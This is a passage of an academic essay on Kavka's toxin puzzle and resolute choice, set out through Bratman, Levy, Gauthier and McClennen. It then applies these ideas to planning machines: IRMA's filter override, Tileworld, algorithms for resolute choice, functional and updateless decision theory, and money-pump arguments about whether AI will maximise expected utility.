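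In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) sets out the two principles behind the problem. The linking principle forbids forming an intention that you believe you should rationally abandon when the time comes. According to the standard view, what you should do depends on how you rank your options when you act. Sophisticated choosers accept both principles. Resolute choosers accept the linking principle but reject the standard view, holding that what they should do depends on how they ranked their options when they made the plan. Holton compares a resolute chooser to a machine locked into its plan.

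Bratman keeps the linking principle and adds a no-regret condition. Under this condition, you should stick to an intention you now prefer to drop if, at the end of the plan, you would be glad you had stuck to it and would regret it if you hadn't. Ann's intention to stop at one beer meets the condition, because later in the evening she will be glad if she stopped and sorry if she went on drinking. She should therefore refuse the second beer even though she wants it.

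The intention to drink the toxin fails because someone who drank it would be ill for a day and would have had the million anyway, while she would have nothing to regret if she left it alone. She can foresee at midnight that she should abandon the intention, so by the linking principle she cannot form it. Hinchman (2016), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, contrasts this with an offer to pay for the drinking itself. That would be an ordinary case of temptation, in which she could keep her resolve by remembering that she would be glad to have gone through with it.

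The result of Bratman's test depends on what she compares when she looks back. She will regret drinking if she compares it with keeping the money and not drinking, but if she compares her whole plan with never having made it, she will be glad to be a million dollars richer. Gauthier uses the second comparison to decide whether to keep a commitment, so he can object that the test assumes the answer it was meant to support. Bratman can reply that people regret what they could have avoided, and that in the afternoon she could have avoided being ill without losing the money.

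The condition also seems too strict. Holton describes Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and promises lasting commitment to whichever of them he is with. He is destroying everyone's trust, and it would be rational for him to choose one woman and stay with her. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret his choice whatever he does, so he fails the second part of the test. If he is discontented by nature, he will have regrets whatever he does, so he fails the first part.

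In Hinchman's counterexample, a woman is about to join a cult that will make her hate her parents. She plans to spend a week showing them her love while she still feels it. She expects to regret the visit for the rest of her life, but she can still form the intention and has good reason to carry it out. Hinchman therefore sets aside regrets that come from this kind of change in outlook and asks whether she can imagine the plan's end without regretting that she trusted her earlier intention. Hinchman thinks this test still rules out intending to drink the toxin.

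The cases of Yuri and the cult member show that an intention can fail Bratman's test and still deserve to be carried out. This gives only a little support to drinking the toxin. Yuri can regain people's trust by staying with one woman, and the parents will have a week with a daughter who loves them, but drinking the toxin accomplishes nothing comparable.

### Being rational to become irrational

Levy accepts that it is rational to intend to drink the toxin but denies that it is rational to drink it. If he is right, it would be rational tonight to become someone who will act irrationally tomorrow. Suppose a pill would make you carry out whatever you had planned, and the billionaire allowed it. You would have an excellent reason to take the pill, but that wouldn't make drinking the toxin any more sensible.

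You could resist this conclusion by treating the intention as a promise to yourself. Levy replies that a promise you made only to get rich creates no moral obligation. At most it creates a practical one, which exists to serve your interests. By the afternoon, not drinking serves those interests better because it spares you a day of pain.

Gauthier calls the plan to drink rational because its outcome is better than that of the alternative plan. Levy asks why he doesn't judge the drinking in the same way, by comparing its outcome with that of not drinking, which is better. To show that drinking is rational, Gauthier would have to show that an act gets its rationality from the plan it belongs to, and Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work. People may well do better over a lifetime by sticking to good plans, but some of those plans could still include irrational acts. Gauthier also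 can't defend his principle by saying that people benefit from accepting it, since he agrees that a useful belief may be false.

Levy's demand for equal treatment is reasonable but not compulsory. A firm can choose an expenses policy because it saves money, then judge each claim by whether it fits the policy rather than by whether paying it would save money. But if an accountant could see that the policy was wasting money in a particular case, Smart's question would come up again.

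Gauthier replies that a position like Levy's makes rational deliberation self-defeating. This is a serious fault if a theory of rationality is supposed to guide deliberation, as Gauthier believes. It matters less if the theory is supposed to identify which acts are rational, because the true answer might be inconvenient to believe. Much of their disagreement stems from their different views of what such a theory is for.

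Levy's view doesn't guarantee anyone the million either, because an intention can be rational to have and still be impossible to form. Levy leaves open whether Kavka was right to infer that you can't intend to drink because drinking would be irrational.

### Giving back one dollar

A defender of the plan to drink can challenge these critics with a case in which the act costs only a dollar. Suppose the billionaire pays you a million dollars if you intend tonight to give him back one dollar tomorrow, after the money has arrived. The other rules stay the same. You end up with $999,999 if you form the intention and carry it out, and with nothing if you don't form it. Yet giving back the dollar brings you no benefit, so by the critics' reasoning a rational person who understands the offer can't intend to do it. The defender considers this absurd.

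The example is effective, but it doesn't show which step in the critics' reasoning is wrong. Their arguments never depended on how bad the illness was. If past success can't justify a painful last step, it can't justify a mildly unpleasant one either, and a critic can accept that strange conclusion.

Our intuition may also come from something the puzzle excludes. Most people would happily give a dollar to someone who had just made them rich, out of gratitude or because they wouldn't miss it. Rudy-Hiller could use this motive to explain why they can form the intention to pay, without granting that an intention alone gives them a reason to act. If we raise the sum until they care about losing it, and assume that they feel no gratitude, the critics' conclusion looks less absurd.

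A critic can also raise the payment to $999,999. The plan then leaves you with one dollar, which both of your selves prefer to nothing. If the dollar matters to you, McClennen's reasoning seems to support handing over almost a million dollars that you already have. Many people will find that as hard to accept as the claim that you can't intend to give back one dollar. Intuitions about these cases vary with the size of the payment, but the principles on both sides don't depend on it. The case where you give back one dollar makes the critics' position harder to accept but does not refute it.

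A more modest claim survives, that whether a person can rationally form such an intention may depend on how much control she has over forming and revising her intentions. Someone who knows she would change her mind can't rationally count on succeeding, but trying may be worthwhile if she has even a small chance. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of forming the intention and giving back the dollar, the attempt is worth about $100 to her on average, so she should try if she would make the effort for less than that. Levy could accept this calculation, because it shows only that she should try to form the intention, not that handing over the dollar would be rational.

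## Whether artificial agents should be built to keep such intentions

Bratman rejects resolute choice for people, but he ends his 1992 article by conjecturing that it may suit machines. An engineer building a planning machine has to give it some policy for when to reconsider its intentions. She can work out which policy will do best over the machine's working life and install it, even if that policy would make the machine drink the toxin.

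Smart's charge of rule-worship does not apply here, because the engineer defends the rule by its results and the machine only follows it. Bratman doesn't claim that an engineer comparing policies would always find resolute choice best. Depending on what the machine will encounter, a policy of reopening a plan whenever dropping it is obviously better might do best. For example, a machine that will never deal with anyone who can read its intentions has little to gain from being willing to drink the toxin.

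The conjecture assumes that the machine leaves its own policies alone. A machine that could examine its policies, judge them by their results and rewrite them would be a reflective agent in Bratman's sense. In the afternoon it would face the same overwhelming case against drinking as a person does. (The contrast with people isn't perfectly sharp either, since no one can re-examine every rule by which she reasons.)

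Such a machine might still make itself resolute before midnight. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, make a similar point about causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the act whose effects will be best. Given the chance, an agent that follows this theory would rewrite itself to use a different theory in future problems, but would keep using the old one in problems already under way. Before the scan, it would want to turn itself into a machine that will drink. But a machine that can rewrite itself at midnight can presumably do so again in the afternoon, when drinking brings no further benefit. To win the money, it would have to remove its ability to reverse the change, or change the standard by which it decides whether to reverse it. The first would be a form of precommitment, with the inflexibility that McClennen complained of, while the second would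 make the machine resolute. Bratman's conjecture therefore holds for a self-revising machine only if the engineer puts some policies out of its reach, or if the machine is also resolute about revising them.

### When a planning machine reopens a decision

In 1988 Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack published a design for a planning agent with limited time and computing power, which later became known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). As Cariani explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, the agent stores its beliefs, its desires, its current plans and a library of plans it knows about. A filter discards any option that conflicts with the current plans, and the agent compares the merits of only those that remain. For example, an agent that has booked a trip to New York to see a musical doesn't weigh up every other way of spending the weekend.

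A further component, the filter override, lets some conflicting options through. If a favourite musician announces a concert near home that weekend, the override may pass the concert on to deliberation, and the agent may then keep the trip or cancel it. The override has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. It will make mistakes, because if an override that took so little computation always predicted the result of deliberation, the agent would not need to deliberate.

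The 1988 article doesn't specify what should trigger the override. Pollack and Ringuette later tested one trigger in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent pushes tiles into holes to score points while new holes keep appearing. Their agent reconsidered when a new hole was worth more than its current target by some fixed margin. Kinny and Georgeff used a version of the same world to test a simpler policy, reconsidering after a fixed number of steps. Agents that always finished what they had started did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast.

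Cariani wants a rule that would work outside Tileworld. Comparing the overall desirability of two options won't do, because that takes about as much work as deliberation. He proposes that the agent compare them on single features that it can assess at little or no cost, such as the points for a hole or the distance to it. It reopens the decision if, for at least one such feature *d*,

*d*(alternative) − *d*(current plan) > *τ*,

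where *τ* is a threshold for that feature. Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 3 points when one worth 7 appears. It reconsiders if its threshold for points is below 4. It may still decide that the new hole is too far away.

Cariani does not discuss the toxin, but his rule gives a clear result for it. In the afternoon, not drinking is better than drinking by 10 on illness, a feature the machine can assess without extra effort. If its threshold for illness is below 10, it will reopen the decision, deliberate and decide not to drink. McClennen's brain scanner would have detected this at midnight, so the machine would get nothing.

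An engineer could set the threshold above 10. The machine would then drink the toxin, but it would still refuse a lethal one because refusing would gain it much more. The same threshold would also make it overlook unexpected chances to avoid a day of illness in its ordinary work. McClennen's resolute agent would not have this problem, because she reconsiders when events depart from what she expected. Cariani's rule depends instead on how much the agent would gain, so to build a resolute machine, the engineer would have to add a check for new information.

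The filter also serves a different purpose, since it saves an agent from deliberating about every option. A machine with unlimited computing power could consider them all, so it would not need a filter, but it would still need to be resolute to win the million dollars.

### Computing the best whole plan

Computers usually solve problems with several decisions by working backwards from the final nodes, as a sophisticated chooser does. Some researchers have instead designed algorithms for resolute choice, mostly for agents who don't know the relevant probabilities.

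Fargier, Jeantet and Spanjaard, in *Resolute Choice in Sequential Decision Problems with Multiple Priors*, give an example with an urn in which a third of the balls are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone tosses a fair coin and then draws a ball. The agent bets on red or black if the coin lands heads, and on red or yellow if it lands tails. Suppose a correct bet pays $27 on red and $30 on black or yellow. The agent is cautious, so she values each bet at its average payoff under the worst possible mix of balls.

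After heads, a bet on red is worth a third of $27, or $9. A bet on black is worth nothing, because there may be no black balls. She will therefore bet on red, and for the same reason she will bet on red after tails. Working backwards gives a plan worth $9. But suppose she plans to bet on black after heads and yellow after tails. If *b* is the share of black balls, the share of yellow balls is 2/3 − *b*, and her chance of winning is

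½ × *b* + ½ × (2/3 − *b*) = 1/3.

The unknown share cancels out, so this plan is worth $10 whatever the mix. A resolute agent adopts it and bets on black when the coin lands heads, although she would bet on red if she chose afresh.

Like the toxin drinker, she violates separability, and a critic could object that the hedge no longer protects her because the coin has already landed. But her conflict has a different source, since it would disappear if she assigned each colour a single probability and maximised her average payoff. Doing so wouldn't help the toxin drinker, who is already certain of all the relevant facts.

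Finding the best whole plan can take a lot of computation. Fargier and colleagues prove that even evaluating one plan is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on every large problem. Their algorithm works backwards but keeps every partial plan that might belong to the best whole plan, choosing among complete plans only at the end. When the unknown probabilities at different points in the tree don't constrain one another, ordinary backward calculation finds the best plan, and their program solved trees with almost three million nodes in about a minute. Without that simplification, it failed to solve some trees only ten levels deep within 1,000 seconds.

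Another question is whether the later selves will cooperate. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, first presented in 1998, calls unconditional obedience to the first plan a dictatorship of the initial self and looks for gentler arrangements. The selves' main shared goal is to avoid dominated plans. A plan is dominated if another available plan would do at least as well whatever happened and better in some cases. In the weakest arrangement, the selves agree only that each step must belong to at least one undominated plan. This protects the agent from money pumps, but the combined steps can still form a dominated plan, because each self may take a step from a different undominated plan.

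Jaffray therefore has the selves choose among substrategies taken from complete undominated plans, and he allows for limits on their willingness to cooperate. Each self accepts a plan if it is at most a fixed amount worse for her than the best plan she knows she could get the later selves to follow. If no plan meets everyone's limit, cooperation fails. In the toxin puzzle, the afternoon self would have to tolerate a loss of 10 to drink. Gauthier's limit is more favourable to drinking, because by his comparison she has gained 90.

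### Acting as one would have resolved

Yudkowsky and Soares want agents to get the benefits of commitment without committing in advance. In their functional decision theory, an agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed procedure and asks which output would lead to the best result. Two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, wherever they are. Similarly, an agent who faces an accurate predictor should assume that if her procedure had a different output, the prediction would have been different too. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among the people who had similar ideas before them.

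A problem from Derek Parfit illustrates functional decision theory. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you agree to pay her $1,000 when you arrive. She can't make you pay, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once you are in the city, paying has no further benefit, so causal decision theory tells you not to pay. You know this in the desert, so you can't honestly say that you will pay, and the driver will probably leave you there. If the driver is equally accurate with honest and dishonest passengers, someone who would refuse to pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while someone who would pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Functional decision theory tells you to pay.

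The hitchhiker resembles the toxin drinker, since each must do something unpleasant after receiving the benefit. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's description, the driver helps only if she predicts that the hitchhiker will pay. A hitchhiker who sincerely meant to pay and then changed his mind would prove her prediction wrong, whereas someone who sincerely meant to drink the toxin and then changed his mind would still have met the billionaire's terms.

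This difference matters to a functional decision theorist, who asks what depends on the output of her decision procedure. The driver's prediction clearly depends on it, but the scanner's reading does only if she can't intend to drink the toxin while expecting not to. Kavka holds that she can't, and if he is right, she has a reason to drink. McClennen's stricter test removes this complication because only those who will carry out the intention get paid, so his version has much the same structure as the hitchhiker problem.

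Yudkowsky and Soares also partly answer the worry that McClennen's scanner simply rewards resoluteness. They think a problem is fair if it rewards people for what they will predictably do, and unfair if it rewards them for how they decide. McClennen's scanner looks fair by this standard, because it pays anyone who intends to drink and will do so, whatever her reasons. Kavka's scanner is harder to classify, because it rewards a state of mind.

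A resolute passenger pays because she resolved to in the desert, but a functional decision theorist needs no such resolution, because she does what she would have committed herself to doing. McClennen considered dropping the requirement of an actual resolution. In a note quoted in *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he allows that an agent may treat as relevant "what one would have resolved to do at some antecedent point" had she considered the matter. Piper goes further and makes this a requirement of rationality. In an example in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Phoebe never promised to drive Timothy to the hospital, but she must act as if she had, because she had earlier committed herself to being his friend. Her duty still rests on a commitment she actually made, which functional decision theory doesn't require.

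Updateless decision theory goes furthest in this direction. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* presents it as a response to dynamic inconsistency, the conflict between an agent's desires at different times. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before she learned what situation she was in. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin and, when it lands tails, asks you for $100. He explains that he would have given you $10,000 after heads, but only if he had predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of this arrangement. Before the toss, a policy of paying would have been worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

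An ordinary resolute chooser has made no plan in this case, so she pays only if a resolution she would have made counts as much as one she did make. Gauthier would tell her to keep the money, at least if the situation arises only once, because paying leaves her worse off than she would have been without such a policy. The toxin is a much easier case, since the person who drinks it has already received the million.

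Functional decision theory requires an agent to consider what would follow if her procedure gave an output that it logically cannot give. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to do this, and they call it the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They also argue that a correct theory of rationality should not imply that people should stop using it. Some causal decision theorists accept that theirs does, much as Levy accepts that it could be rational to become someone who will act irrationally. An engineer doesn't need to settle that dispute, but she does need to know how often her machine will meet accurate predictors. She may expect it to meet them more often than a person does, since other people may be able to read its code or run copies of it.

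### Exploitation and expected utility

Resolute choice also bears on an argument about what advanced AI will be like. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number for how good it is, weights the numbers by their probabilities, and chooses the option with the highest total. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) examines the argument that sufficiently capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility. The argument relies on a theorem that any agent whose preferences meet four conditions behaves this way. One of the conditions, transitivity, rules out circular preferences like those in Rabinowicz's money pump. According to the argument, a trader could lead an agent that violates any of the conditions through a series of trades to a certain loss. On this view, developers will work hard to make their systems competent, so advanced systems will not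 be exploitable in this way and will therefore meet the conditions.

A money pump of this sort works only if the agent chooses afresh at each offer. Rabinowicz showed that a resolute trader with circular preferences can decide at the start where to stop. An engineer could therefore protect a machine from the pump by changing how it carries out plans, without changing its preferences. Jaffray similarly argues that computer programs that help people make decisions need not be restricted to expected utility. Gustafsson (2022) uses money-pump arguments to defend all the conditions, and his book includes a chapter titled "Against Resolute Choice".

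The protection can fail if the trader reveals his offers one at a time. Each offer is then new information, so a resolute machine may make a new plan each time and lose money anyway. It might avoid this by following the plan it would have made had it foreseen all the offers, but it would have to work out what it would have foreseen.

Bales rejects the argument on other grounds. One of the conditions, continuity, concerns how agents trade off risks, and nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for someone who violates it. The closest case is an agent who will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small. That may be unwise, but she does avoid the risk in return. Bales also doubts that complete protection against exploitation is worthwhile. Exploiters would need to know the machine's preferences and have the means to exploit them, and they could often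 lie to it or threaten it instead. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets.

His last objection applies to resolute agents. Any behaviour counts as maximising expected utility if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. We could say that the toxin drinker prefers being ill after keeping her plan to being well after abandoning it. She would then be an expected-utility maximiser, but only because we had included her resoluteness in her utilities. If we count only money and health, she no longer counts as one, because she drinks the toxin when a stranger with the same preferences and the same million would refuse. We learn nothing from the claim that a machine will maximise expected utility unless we know what its utilities can depend on, including whether they can depend on its past plans.
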